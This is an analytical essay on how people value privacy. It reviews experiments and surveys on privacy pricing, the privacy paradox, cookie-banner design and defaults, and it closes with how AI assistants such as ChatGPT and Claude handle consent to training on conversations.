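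The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A woman who holds the anonymous card thinks about losing her privacy, while one who holds the tracked card thinks about losing $2. Shane Frederick, a professor of marketing at Yale, suggested another explanation to the researchers. People may refuse to sell their privacy to signal that their dignity is not for sale, and refuse to buy it because they reject the suggestion that they were entitled to less in the first place. If he is right, some of the women who would not pay $2 may have cared a great deal about privacy.

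### What users of AI assistants would pay

People tell AI assistants things they would not tell a shop. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an assistant in the past month. Zou recruited them in June 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and weighted their answers to match the ages and education of AI users generally.

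Each respondent made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, and could also pick neither. The plans varied at random in their monthly price and in whether humans reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou then fitted a model in which each plan has a score:

V = β_review × Review + β_train × Train + β_ads × Ads + β_price × Price

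Review is 1 if humans read the conversations and 0 if they do not, and Train and Ads work in the same way. The chance that someone picks plan A over plan B is e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B)), so people are more likely to pick the plan with the higher score, but they don't always do so. The computer finds the coefficients, the β's, that best fit people's choices.

A coefficient is hard to interpret by itself, but dividing it by the price coefficient converts it to dollars. Suppose β_price is −0.04 per dollar and β_review is −0.448. Human review then lowers a plan's score as much as an extra 0.448 / 0.04 = 11.2 dollars a month would. If two plans cost the same and differ only in human review, people choose the one without it about 61 percent of the time. If the plan without review costs $11.20 more, the scores are equal and people choose each plan half the time. That price difference is the WTP.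 These coefficients are illustrative, but they imply effects close to those Zou reports, which are 11.6 percentage points for human review and about one point for each dollar of price.

| What the user avoids | Average value per month | Non-sensitive tasks | Highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | about the same | about the same |
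| Training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

The figure for human review is nearly the price of a Bee subscription. The most concerned users put it at more than $15 and valued avoiding training at almost $7. Respondents still named price most often as the main reason for their choices (38 percent), followed by human review (29 percent) and training and sponsored answers (16 percent each).

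Zou points out that policy debates concentrate on training, though users placed the least value on keeping their conversations out of it. This is perhaps because people can more easily picture a contractor reading about their divorce than the effect of the same conversation on a model. Companies may find it hard to sell protection from training and protection from human review separately, because people often read conversations to improve a product, as Meta's reviewers do with voice recordings.

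More than 80 percent of respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60 percent did not know whether their assistant was trained on those conversations. Only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou counted how many of five protective steps each person had taken, such as deleting chat history or using a temporary chat. Other things being equal, people who knew their assistant's training policy had taken 0.34 more steps than those who did not, and each additional point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more steps.

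Zou concludes that knowledge matters more than concern, but the gap is smaller than that suggests, because scoring two points higher on concern is associated with as many extra protective steps as knowing the training policy. The survey also doesn't show that people learn about the policy before they take these steps, since someone may learn about it when she opens the settings to delete her history. Together, the factors in the model explain only 18 percent of the variation in protective steps.

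The dollar values are less certain than their ranking. Nobody had to pay for a plan, and people spending imaginary money may give little weight to prices. This would make β_price too small and all the dollar values too high, since each is a coefficient divided by β_price. If real customers were twice as sensitive to price, avoiding human review would be worth $5.60. This may have happened, since a $10 difference in price moved choices by only about 10 percentage points, whereas Egan and colleagues found in card records that paying customers of AI services respond strongly to price. The ranking of the three protections would not change, because the same β_price divides them all. Zou describes the figures as relative valuations, not market prices.

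She also left the "neither" answers out of the model, so the values describe only people who would take one of the plans. Including people who rejected both because they never pay for software would probably lower the values, while including people who rejected both because they trust no AI company with their conversations might raise them. The model also gives one average for everybody, which could hide a large group who would pay nothing and a smaller one who would pay a lot.

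Weighting by age and education cannot correct for every difference between the sample and other users. People who join Prolific are paid to answer questions about themselves, so they may mind sharing data less. Zou works for Profound, a company whose software helps businesses track how AI assistants mention them. Profound's customers have a commercial interest in what assistants say, including in sponsored answers, though it is not obvious which results would suit the company.

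### Who owns the data at the start

AT&T once charged $70 a month for internet service if the customer let the company monitor her browsing and $99 for the same service if she did not, according to IPdigIT's *Putting a price on privacy* (2014). A customer who thinks of her browsing history as her own will see the $29 difference as a charge for keeping it private, while one who thinks AT&T may use whatever passes through its network will see it as a discount for allowing monitoring. If these customers are like the women at the mall, more of the first kind will choose the $99 plan.

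This is a problem for Posner's argument about voluntary exchange. Economists usually add that when bargaining is easy, it makes little difference who owns something at first, because whoever values it more will end up with it. Bargaining was easy at the mall, yet the starting point made a great difference. Suppose tracking each of 100 shoppers is worth $2 to a retailer. About 52 shoppers will keep their data private if the law gives it to them, but about 10 will buy it back if the law gives it to the retailer. Both results come from voluntary choices, and an economist who saw only one of them could easily take it as the measure of what privacy is worth.

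The women who kept the anonymous card gave up $2 they could have had. This weakens one reason a defender of the acceptance argument might have for preferring the lower figure, which is that people who pay for privacy have to give something up for it. The choices of the groups that started with neither card are not a neutral measure either, because they may have depended on which card the sheet described first.

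The higher figure also does not show that shoppers should own the data. Acquisti and colleagues suggest that their findings may help justify policies that protect people from their own "suboptimal decisions". The two groups in their experiment chose inconsistently, but the experiment cannot show which group chose badly.

Lin's experiment gives the defender a better reply, because people there did start out in control of their answers, and many sold them for about 33 cents each. Giving people ownership of facts like gender and age might therefore change little about who ends up with the data, but it would change who gets paid. If a woman would sell her bicycle for $20, a shop that wants it still has to pay her the $20. Likewise, a company isn't entitled to take her browsing history for nothing just because she would sell it for little. To justify taking it, the company needs another argument,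 such as Posner's point that asking every magazine subscriber would cost more than the information is worth.

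## Why people agree to collection they say they dislike

Price experiments can show that people give up data for little money, but not why the same people tell pollsters they dislike the collection. The reason affects how far their choices support the acceptance argument. Researchers have five main explanations for this privacy paradox, and each makes different predictions about someone like the woman who complains to a pollster and then buys a Bee.

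A person who tells a pollster she dislikes data collection may still choose a device that keeps transcripts of what she says. She may not care much about privacy, despite her answer, in which case she would ignore protection even if it were free and easy to use. She may care but give in to temptation, because the device is useful today and any harm is far off. She should then regret some of her choices and, if she knows her own weakness, look for ways to limit her choices in advance. She may be unable to judge the risk because she can't find out what will happen to her transcripts, and better information should then change what she does. She may have resigned herself to losing control, so information would help her only if it came with control that worked. Or her answer and her choice may be consistent, because the pollster asked about companies in general and she was choosing one device.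 Her opinion of that device should then match her choice fairly well.

Several of these can be true at once, even of the same person.

### Indifference

In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, uses the term "behavior valuation argument" for the view that people's behavior is the best measure of how much they value privacy. Some evidence supports this view. In research from 2005 cited by Cofone, nearly 90 percent of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, but almost 90 percent agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card. In several simulations of online shopping, people who had expressed high concern revealed as much about themselves as people who had expressed low concern.

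In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023), a survey of 5,101 American adults, 29 percent said privacy was not that big of a deal to them. But 81 percent were concerned about how companies use their data, so indifference can't easily explain why most people agree to collection.

The view that people don't care about privacy also fits badly with how much their prices for personal information vary. Cofone describes a study in which people valued facts about their offline lives, such as their date of birth, about three times as highly as their browsing history. In another, people wanted more money to reveal their age or weight if they thought it was undesirable, even though revealing it had no direct consequences. And the women at the Pittsburgh mall were far more likely to choose anonymity when they already had it, whereas someone who cared nothing about privacy would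 have taken the extra $2 in either case.

### Temptation and uncertainty

Economists say that people discount the future when they give a later benefit or harm less weight than an immediate one. According to the temptation explanation, people discount unevenly, giving extra weight to whatever they can have right away. Suppose a woman counts anything that does not arrive today at 60 percent of its value. If she can have $100 now or $150 in a year, she takes the $100, because the $150 feels like $90. If she can have $100 in three months or $150 in fifteen months, she plans to wait for the $150, because it feels like $90 and the $100 feels like $60. Three months later, the $100 is available immediately and she changes her mind. A person with this habit might sincerely plan to protect her privacy but press "agree" when it lets her use an app right away.

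Cofone uses the same two pairs of payments to show that someone can make the same initial choices without being tempted. She only has to be unsure whether she will get the money. Suppose there is an even chance that the company promising it is sound and will never fail. Otherwise it is shaky, and has a one-in-two chance of failing in every three-month period. The expected values are then:

- $150 in a year: 150 × (½ + ½ × (½)⁴) = $79.69, so she takes the $100 now.
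- $100 in three months: 100 × (½ + ½ × ½) = $75.00.
- $150 in fifteen months: 150 × (½ + ½ × (½)⁵) = $77.34, so she plans to wait.

Unlike the tempted woman, she sticks to her plan, so her choices are consistent even though they looked impatient. If the company survives the first three months, the chance that it is sound rises to two in three. Waiting another year for the $150 is then worth about $103, which is still better than taking $100.

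This reasoning is harder to apply to privacy. In the example, uncertainty makes a future benefit worth less. A data leak is a future harm, and not knowing its probability does not make it smaller on average. If the chance of a leak is equally likely to be 10 or 50 percent, the expected harm is the same as with a known chance of 30 percent. Cofone argues that people downplay a harm that is vague or hard to picture. That is plausible, but it resembles the biases his explanation was supposed to replace. A person who dislikes uncertainty could just as well refuse to share anything.

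### Cofone's voucher experiment

The two explanations differ in what people should be willing to pay for. Someone who expects to give in to temptation would be willing to pay to commit herself in advance, much as some people leave their credit cards at home before going to a casino. If she lacks information instead, she would be willing to pay to keep her options open until she has learned more.

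Cofone tested this on 357 Americans recruited through the survey company Qualtrics. After they answered a few questions about themselves and their coffee habits, he offered them a Starbucks voucher worth $7 if they let him publish their name and favorite drink on a promotional website, and $5 if they did not. They could choose immediately or wait a week for an email with more details about the website. Either way, they received the voucher a week after that email.

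In the control group, the timing of the decision did not affect the value of the vouchers. In another group, people who waited lost $1 from whichever voucher they chose, and in the last group, people who decided immediately lost $1.

| Group | $2 less, private, chosen now | $2 more, public, chosen now | Decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing is free (119 people) | 25.2% | 52.9% | 21.8% |
| Waiting costs $1 (118 people) | 20.3% | 65.3% | 14.4% |
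| Deciding now costs $1 (120 people) | 10.0% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

Charging people for an immediate decision raised the share who waited by 39 percentage points, while charging them for waiting lowered it by only 7.4 points, a drop that could be due to chance. The share who immediately committed themselves to privacy fell from 25.2 to 10 percent when doing so cost a dollar. Cofone concludes that people value flexibility more than commitment, and that uncertainty drives their choices more than temptation does.

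The contrast between 39 and 7.4 points overstates the difference between the two charges, because only 21.8 percent of the control group waited, so the share could rise much further than it could fall. The difference is much smaller as a proportion of the people who could have switched. The charge for waiting moved about a third of those who would otherwise have waited, while the charge for deciding now moved about half of those who would otherwise have decided immediately.

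Many of the people who started waiting may not have wanted information. Someone who does not care when she decides will probably choose immediately to get it over with if waiting doesn't change the value of her voucher. If waiting adds a dollar to a $4 or $6 voucher, she will wait, even if she has no interest in the website.

The choices of people who gave up a dollar for their preferred timing are more informative. Seventeen of 118 paid to wait and 47 of 120 paid to decide immediately, so by this measure more people wanted to be finished than wanted flexibility. But 35 of those 47 took the public voucher, so they were not resisting temptation, and Cofone counts only the other 12 as paying for commitment. Comparing the 17 with the 12 is fair, but chance could easily produce a gap that small, and he acknowledges that the numbers are low.

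The experiment also involved little temptation, as Cofone himself says. Nobody received a voucher at the moment of choosing, whereas in ordinary life an app opens as soon as the user agrees. Only people who foresee their own weakness will pay to guard against it, so those who don't foresee it would seem in this experiment to need no help. Cofone accepts that people may be tempted to use an app that then collects their data in ways they can't assess, which is the usual situation when someone installs one.

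Cofone's best evidence for uncertainty may come from outside the experiment. Social media users do not typically promise themselves to stop sharing and then fail, as dieters do. When they complain about targeted advertising, they tend to call it "creepy", which suggests surprise at what a company knew more than regret at having told it. Cofone admits that this is casual observation. He does not report which voucher the people who waited finally chose. A shift after they read about the website would have been direct evidence that information mattered.

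### When people know that data might leak

Erlei and colleagues tested the effect of uncertainty more directly in their online shopping experiment. A participant earned 20 coins (at 50 coins to the dollar) by choosing a standard basket of products, or 35 by giving three facts about herself to an AI assistant that personalized the basket. If the data then leaked to the pricing algorithm, she would pay 30 coins more in the next stage.

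Some participants knew the chance of a leak was 30 percent, while others knew only that it was between 10 and 50 percent. Some of those who risked a leak gave the assistant their gender, age and income range, and others gave it data about their preferences, such as their attitude to risk. In the comparison groups, everyone who used the assistant gave it their gender, age and income range. Their data could not leak, and a lottery decided whether they had to pay the same charge.

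Let p be the chance of a leak that a participant expects, and c her dislike of a leak apart from the money, measured in coins. If she cares only about average earnings and this dislike, she uses the assistant when

35 − 30p − c > 20, which means c < 15 − 30p.

At p = 0.3, she declines only if her dislike of a possible leak outweighs the expected gain of 6 coins, or 12 cents. If she fears that p is 0.5, the expected gain is zero, and any dislike is enough to make her decline.

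When participants knew the odds, about half used the assistant, whether they faced a leak or a lottery. When the odds were unclear, 56 percent of the lottery group used it, compared with 42 percent of those whose preference data might leak and 34 percent of those whose gender, age and income range might leak. Only the combination of a possible leak and unclear odds put people off. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people who do not know the odds of a leak assume something close to the worst, so even a mild dislike is enough to put them off.

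Uncertainty made people share less, which is the opposite of what Cofone's explanation requires. Earlier research does not settle the matter. Erlei and colleagues mention one study in which people valued their data less when they were unsure who would receive it, and another in which people preferred not to know the exact chance of a privacy violation. The results may differ because participants in the shopping experiment had just read that their data might leak and what it would cost them, while customers signing up for a real service see no such warning or skip it. An unclear risk may frighten only the people who are thinking about it.

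The groups had only about 100 people each. The result for preference data is less certain than the result for gender, age and income, because the 14-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points and the lottery group had shared a different kind of data. The stakes were also small, at 60 cents for a leak, and the only recipient was an algorithm. People might react more strongly if a human could read the leaked data.

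### Resignation

Joseph Turow, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks people agree to data collection because they are resigned to it, an explanation missed both by marketers who talk about a fair exchange and by academics who blame ignorance. Turow, Hennessy and Draper surveyed 1,506 American internet users by telephone in early 2015 for *The Tradeoff Fallacy*. They counted a person as resigned if she agreed that she wanted control over what marketers could learn about her online and also that she had come to accept having little. Fifty-eight percent agreed with both statements.

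Few people thought discounts or free services were a fair exchange for their data. Ninety-one percent disagreed that a discount entitled companies to collect information about them without their knowledge, and 71 percent disagreed that free Wi-Fi entitled a store to monitor what they did online. Across three such statements, an average of only 21 percent agreed. Yet 43 percent said they would let their usual supermarket record all their purchases in return for discounts.

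Acceptance fell when interviewers named things the supermarket might infer from the purchases. Thirty-three percent would still take the discount if the store inferred whether they bought low-fat food, 21 percent if it inferred their family's health or their income, and 19 percent if it inferred their race or ethnicity. This suggests that many people had not thought about inferences when they first said yes. Hearing one sensitive possibility after another may also have encouraged them to say no.

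Turow and colleagues conclude that many Americans appear to trade their data for benefits because they are resigned. Their figures do not support this very well. Among people who accepted the supermarket's offer, 57 percent were resigned, almost exactly the same share as in the whole sample. The correlation between resignation and accepting the various discounts was −0.01, while the correlation between believing in such tradeoffs and accepting them was 0.56. Turow and colleagues acknowledge the missing relationship, but reply that resigned people greatly outnumber believers, so most people who give up data will be resigned. That is true, but it would also be true if resignation had no effect on whether people give up their data.

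The supermarket question was perhaps a poor test of resignation, because people could refuse the offer. Resignation should matter more when refusing seems pointless, for example when a person expects ten other companies to collect the same information anyway. A survey could test this by varying how much privacy a refusal would protect.

In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 73 percent of Americans thought they had little or no control over the data companies collect about them, and 67 percent said they had little or no understanding of what companies did with it, up from 59 percent in 2019. Sixty-one percent doubted that anything they did to manage their privacy would make a difference. But 78 percent trusted themselves to make the right decisions about their personal information, and only 37 percent felt overwhelmed by figuring out what to do. Many people therefore seem to trust their own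 judgment but doubt that it will have any effect, which sounds more like resignation than confusion.

People with at least some college experience were more likely to doubt that their efforts mattered (67 percent) than those with less schooling (about half). Turow and colleagues likewise found that people who knew more about marketing practices were more likely to be resigned. These findings give reason to question whether transparency changes behavior. However, Zou's survey found that users who knew whether their AI assistant trained on their conversations took more protective steps. This may be because they could act on that knowledge through the assistant's settings, whereas a shopper who learns how data brokers work may have no obvious way to respond.

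Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, argue that resignation is a rational response to surveillance and that routine business practices encourage it. The term "privacy policy" may confuse people slightly. In the 2015 survey, 65 percent did not know that a website with such a policy may still share their information without permission. But even if companies benefit when people feel helpless, that does not show that they intended to create the feeling, and people may be partly right to feel helpless.

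Resignation also has limits. Hoffmann and Lutz, in *Privacy Cynicism*, describe a related attitude among German internet users as a way of coping that lets people enjoy online services despite serious worries. But Grant (2021), in *Data Capitalism and the User*, reports that Germans in a later study did not think protecting their privacy was entirely futile. And about half of American adults told Pew in 2020 that they had recently rejected a product or service over privacy, which a completely resigned person would have no reason to do.

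Erlei and colleagues also raise the possibility of resignation, because people whose data leaked in the first round of their experiment were much more likely than others to use the assistant in the second. A simpler explanation is that everyone in this group had already chosen the assistant once, since only people who used it in the first round could suffer a leak.

### General concerns and particular choices

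Solove thinks the contradiction researchers have been trying to explain does not exist. Polls measure attitudes to privacy in general, while experiments involve particular facts, recipients and risks. A student who tells a DVD shop her income to save a euro shows how she feels about that shop knowing her income, but not what she thinks about her doctor selling her records or about privacy as a value the law should protect.

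This explains why prices vary so much between types of data, and why acceptance in the supermarket survey depended on what the store would infer. Some inconsistency remains, however. Of the people who would take the supermarket's discount, 40 percent disagreed that it was OK for a store to use information about them to build a picture that improved its services. The two exchanges are similar, and Turow and colleagues treat the mismatch as evidence that few people consistently believe in such exchanges. But people can accept a deal without approving of it, just as a traveler may buy an airport sandwich and think the price is outrageous.

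A person can agree to each of 200 services without agreeing to their combined risk. A defender of the acceptance argument could answer that only the particular choices count, since nobody ever hands over her privacy in general. But Solove argues that managing one's privacy is a vast and never-ending project that "does not scale". If each service has an independent 0.5 percent chance per year of exposing something harmful about her, she could reasonably ignore any one of these risks. The chance that at least one of the 200 services does so in a given year, however, is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, and no consent screen shows her that figure to accept or reject.

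### From explanations to policies

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2015), in *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet*, distinguishes rules that empower people to choose, such as consent requirements and nudges, from rules that protect them whatever they choose, such as limits on data processing and outright bans. He doubts that requiring consent is enough, because people click "OK" on almost any request, especially when they can't use the service otherwise.

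Cofone has more faith in empowering people. He wants companies to disclose what they might infer from people's data, what they will use it for, who else will get it and when any of this changes. Because no disclosure can cover everything, he also supports the right to be forgotten, a European rule that lets people require companies to delete some personal data or remove it from search results. He would extend it to what AI models output when someone enters a person's name.

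He thinks defaults and nudges may be misdirected, since they are usually justified as help with people's impulses. But even if he is right about uncertainty, a protective default also helps a customer who can't judge a risk, because it lets her avoid the risk without judging it. Indifference is not always a reason to leave things alone, either. If the woman with the Bee is indifferent, that is a reason not to protect her from her own choice, but it doesn't justify recording her sister.

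The table therefore gives the policy that each explanation supports most directly, not the only one compatible with it.

| If people agree because they... | Policy with the most direct support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| care little about privacy | No action beyond punishing fraud and broken promises | Their choices already reflect what they want |
| give in to immediate rewards | Protective defaults and ways to commit in advance | They would choose differently if the reward were not in front of them |
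| cannot judge uncertain risks | Transparency and deletion rights | Information improves the first decision, and deletion lets them revise it |
| have resigned themselves to losing control | Limits on use | More notices would tell them about practices they still could not stop |
| have general concerns that particular choices do not express | Limits on how companies use, keep and transfer data | Nobody can manage the combined risk one agreement at a time |

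## How screens and defaults shape consent

Companies design the screens on which people agree to or refuse data collection. The acceptance argument treats each answer as the person's own choice (premise 2), so it matters how much people's answers change when the screen changes. Most of the evidence comes from cookie banners, the boxes in which websites ask permission to use cookies. Researchers can randomly assign people to see different banners and record what they click.

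### How a banner works

A full cookie banner lets visitors accept all cookies, reject all except those the site needs to run, or open a settings page and choose by purpose. The designer decides which of these options appear on the first screen. If there is no "reject" button, visitors who want to refuse have to do it in the settings. The designer also chooses the order and color of the buttons and whether the boxes on the settings page start out ticked. Many visitors close or ignore the banner, so the site also needs a default for them.

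Critics use the term "dark patterns" for designs that steer people toward the answer a company prefers. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) inspected 1,000 consent banners they had collected from popular European websites in August 2018. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, had taken effect three months earlier. On the first screen, 68 percent of the banners offered only a button to agree, and 28 percent offered no choice. Just 3 percent had buttons for both accepting and declining.

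### Six banners assigned at random

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) tested the effect of these designs on 563 Americans recruited through Prolific. Participants installed a browser extension that showed one of six consent banners, picked at random, each time they reached a new website. If the site had its own consent form, the extension tried to pass the person's choice on to it. Participants first visited 20 assigned sites, including Google and Amazon, and then browsed as usual for a week.

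The neutral banner showed all three options equally. The other five hid an option behind the settings button, changed the order or grayed out some buttons. The first figure in each cell of the table is for assigned visits and the second is for ordinary browsing. Figures below the first row are changes in percentage points from the neutral banner.

| Banner | Accept all | Reject all | Close without choosing |
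|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 65% / 61% | 24% / 14% | 8% / 22% |
| "Reject" hidden | +8.3 / +5.4 | −17.8 / −9.4 | +3.9 / +1.9 |
| "Accept" hidden | −46.4 / −42.7 | +19.3 / +8.6 | +23.3 / +30.2 |
| "Accept" on top | +2.0 / +3.8 | −0.7 / −0.1 | −1.0 / −4.1 |
| "Accept" on top, other buttons gray | +3.5 / +3.1 | −1.7 / −1.6 | −1.2 / −2.0 |
| "Reject" on top | +0.3 / +0.4 | +1.4 / +2.0 | −1.2 / −2.3 |

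Most people accepted all cookies even when refusing was just as easy, which supports the acceptance argument. The color and order of the options changed few answers. But hiding the "reject" button cut rejections by about three quarters on assigned visits and two thirds in ordinary browsing. Some people who would have rejected cookies accepted them instead, while others closed the banner or allowed only certain kinds.

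Opening the settings to refuse cookies took people about four extra seconds, and hiding the "accept" button reduced acceptance by about 70 percent. If giving up on refusing to save four seconds shows that someone cares little about tracking, then by the same reasoning the drop in acceptance shows that most people who accept cookies care little about the benefits. A single website probably matters little to most visitors either way, so a small obstacle is enough to decide the outcome.

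American websites usually treat closing a cookie banner as acceptance, but 52 percent of participants believed it meant rejecting cookies. Another 22 percent believed it meant accepting them, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. After taking each person's belief into account, Farronato and colleagues estimate that about 30 percent intended to reject cookies in ordinary browsing, but only 14 percent clicked "reject" on the neutral banner. If that estimate is right, about half of the intended refusals would have failed on a typical American site, even with a neutral banner. The estimate may be somewhat high, because a person who closes a banner may only want to read the page.

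### What people mean by accepting

Among people who accepted cookies, 39 percent mentioned trust in the website as a reason, 22 percent convenience and 18 percent making the site work properly. Jin (2026), an economist at the University of Maryland who discussed the experiment at an FTC conference, asked whether people accept because they fear losing convenience rather than because they want what cookies offer. A small survey by Utz and colleagues suggests that this fear is common. Of 94 visitors to a German website who said what they thought would happen if they clicked "decline", 28 expected to lose access to the site and 17 expected parts of it to stop working.

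Habit may also shape consent. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) asked 228 people to review the design of eight invented news sites, each with a consent request. The requests mentioned no benefit from agreeing, yet most participants agreed to all of them, whether or not the design encouraged it. On average, participants rated how much they had thought about their decisions at 21 out of 100. In a second experiment, however, preselecting refusal or hiding the option to agree led more people to refuse.

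Habit does not fully explain people's choices in the American experiment, because those choices varied by website. People were less likely to accept cookies on adult, political and government sites, and 7 percentage points more likely on sites they normally visited. Of the few who picked particular kinds of cookies, 83 percent allowed them for preferences and site functions, but only 7 percent allowed them for choosing and measuring advertisements. These people may not be typical, but their choices suggest that some people who click "accept all" want only some of the cookies they accept.

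The participants agreed to install software that records the websites they visit, so they may have been unusually relaxed about tracking. In a later version of *Designing Consent*, Lin (2026) compared 320 of them with 471 other Americans and 471 Europeans and found similar attitudes to privacy. This eases the concern, but all three groups came from Prolific, so the comparison cannot show whether people who take paid surveys differ from everyone else. The extension also could not enforce choices on sites without a consent form, so some choices had no effect.

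### Why almost nobody consented in a German experiment

Utz and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They showed different consent notices to more than 80,000 visitors to a German shopping website in late 2018 and early 2019. Some notices had a box for each category of cookies. When the boxes were ticked by default, about 30 percent of visitors on mobile devices and 10 percent on desktop computers accepted everything. When the boxes were unticked, fewer than 0.1 percent did. Utz and colleagues concluded that if websites followed the GDPR's principles of privacy by default and separate consent for each purpose, fewer than 0.1 percent of users would actively consent to third-party cookies.

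The two studies counted different people. The German figures include everyone whose browser finished loading the page, and about 85 percent of the site's visitors normally left within ten seconds. Many of them never responded to the notice. The American percentages cover only banners that people answered or closed.

This is not the main reason for the gap, because even among German visitors who submitted an answer to the category notice, only 0.16 percent accepted everything when the boxes were unticked, compared with 84 percent when they were ticked. The notice had no "accept all" button, so when the boxes were unticked, a visitor had to tick four of them and press "submit" to accept everything, but only had to press "submit" to refuse. The American banner that hid the "accept" button also made accepting harder, and fewer than one person in five accepted.

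More people accepted than declined on the German notice with plain "accept" and "decline" buttons, as in the American experiment. The two studies therefore agree fairly well when the choice is presented in the same way. The 0.1 percent figure is a forecast for one strict design, not the share of people who are willing to accept tracking. It seems low even for that design. In data from about 2,000 websites that used notices by the company Cookiebot, 5.6 percent of people who made a choice accepted everything when the boxes started unticked.

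Visual design mattered more in Germany. On mobile devices, highlighting the only button on a notice raised the share of visitors who clicked it from 39 to 51 percent. In another test, 37 percent of visitors responded to a notice in the bottom left corner, but only 3 percent to a bar across the top. Color and position probably affect whether people respond to a notice more than they affect which answer people give.

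### One answer for every website

Farronato and colleagues also used their results to estimate which rules would be best for users. In their model, a person weighs how much she likes or dislikes each outcome against the effort of reaching it. Suppose being tracked by a site lowers a user's satisfaction by 1 unit and opening the settings lowers it by 1.7 units. If the banner hides the "reject" button in the settings, she accepts, because tracking bothers her less than opening them. If she wrongly thinks closing the banner rejects cookies, she may close it instead and lose the same 1 unit without knowing that the site is tracking her.

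To put these losses in dollars, the researchers valued people's time at roughly what they earn. For someone who earns $42 an hour, the four extra seconds are worth just under 5 cents per site, or about $2.50 a week across 53 sites. The researchers valued everything else in their model relative to that click. They sorted users into acceptors (45 percent), rejectors (18 percent) and discerners (37 percent). Discerners mostly accept but are more willing to pick particular cookies.

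The next table shows how much each group would gain per person per week compared with the usual American arrangement, in which the banner hides "reject" and closing it counts as accepting.

| Arrangement | Average | Acceptors | Discerners | Rejectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral banner, closing rejects | $0.55 | −$0.03 | −$0.15 | $3.54 |
| Neutral banner, closing accepts | $0.62 | $0.23 | $0.20 | $2.51 |
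| The same, and everyone knows what closing does | $0.86 | $0.41 | $0.30 | $3.23 |
| Browser rejects for everyone | $2.95 | $2.07 | $1.81 | $7.66 |
| Browser accepts for everyone | $3.78 | $4.25 | $3.58 | $3.00 |
| Each person chooses once in the browser | $4.60 | $4.25 | $3.58 | $7.66 |

Whether closing a neutral banner accepts or rejects cookies makes almost no difference on average. But if closing accepts, each rejector is about a dollar a week worse off than if it rejects, while each acceptor or discerner gains 26 to 35 cents. The accept default comes out 7 cents ahead on average only because rejectors are a minority. Someone who thinks government should give priority to avoiding the larger individual losses could reasonably choose the reject default.

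Letting people set their cookie preferences once in their browser is worth about $3.70 a week more than the best banner. Most of this gain comes from saving time rather than from better privacy choices. Even a browser that rejected cookies for everyone would be worth about $2 a week more than the best banner, although most people would rather accept. Participants spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each neutral banner in ordinary browsing, and in the model every website shows one. Most Americans see banners less often, so they would save less time.

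The conclusion does not depend much on how people value their time. Lin calculates that the browser setting would still be the better option unless they valued an hour at less than $3.10. At the end of the experiment, 62 percent of participants said they preferred a single setting, and 13 percent preferred to choose site by site.

A browser setting works only if websites obey it. Do Not Track, an earlier signal, relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily, and it failed. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, is available in browsers such as Firefox and Brave, and Farronato and colleagues count 12 US state privacy laws that support it. An EU reform proposal also favors choices made in the browser. Jin warns that websites could get around such a setting with new pop-ups or by fingerprinting (recognizing a device by its technical features). She says similar workarounds appeared after Apple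 introduced its tracking prompt.

The model also assumes that the browser presents the choice fairly and that every user makes one. If a browser company hid the setting, it would recreate the problem with the "reject" button on a much larger scale.

The dollar figures cover only the person who makes the choice. Farronato and colleagues deliberately leave out effects on other people, such as when data from those who accept helps companies draw conclusions about those who refuse. They also leave out websites' gains or losses in revenue. The "best" banner for the people who click on it may therefore not be the best for everyone.

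### Defaults in AI assistants

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, handles consent through an account setting instead of the banner that websites use. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out. This default applies to the free plan and to the paid Plus and Pro plans.

ChatGPT's business and education plans have the opposite default, so OpenAI does not train on those conversations. One likely reason is that an employer with confidential documents can refuse to sign a contract until the terms are acceptable, while an individual can only use the service or leave it.

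OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* explains that users can opt out by opening their profile, then the settings, then "Data Controls", and turning off a switch labeled "Improve the model for everyone". The switch's location makes it a little like a hidden "reject" button, and its name presents sharing as a favor to others. Farronato and colleagues did not test this kind of persuasive wording, so their results do not show how much difference the name makes. Opting out applies only to new conversations, so it does not cover conversations from before the user turned off the switch.

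A user who starts a temporary chat with OpenAI can turn off personalization, but the company may keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. If she saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one, and her account's usual personalization and training settings apply. Someone who chose a temporary chat for privacy may not expect this when she saves it to keep a useful answer.

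Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, changed its rules in 2025. Under *Updates to our consumer terms*, the company keeps a user's conversations for five years if she allows it to train on them and for 30 days if she does not. One answer therefore determines both whether Anthropic may train on her conversations and how long it keeps them. The five-year period applies to new chats and to old ones that she resumes, so resuming a chat, like closing a banner, can affect what happens to her data. The period also covers feedback that users submit about Claude's answers. If she deletes a conversation, Anthropic will not use it for future training.

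In 2026, Meta added an opt-out from AI training for its camera glasses. The setting also affects whether workers can look at an owner's photos and videos. The name of ChatGPT's training switch refers only to improving the model, although the AI users in Zou's survey minded human review much more than training.

The cookie experiments support making the default clear more than they support a single setting for all of a person's AI assistants. Each person has only a few assistants, so a single setting would save little time. Making the default clear could do more good, because most of Zou's respondents did not know whether their assistant was trained on their conversations. People who leave a setting on without knowing about it have not meaningfully agreed to it.

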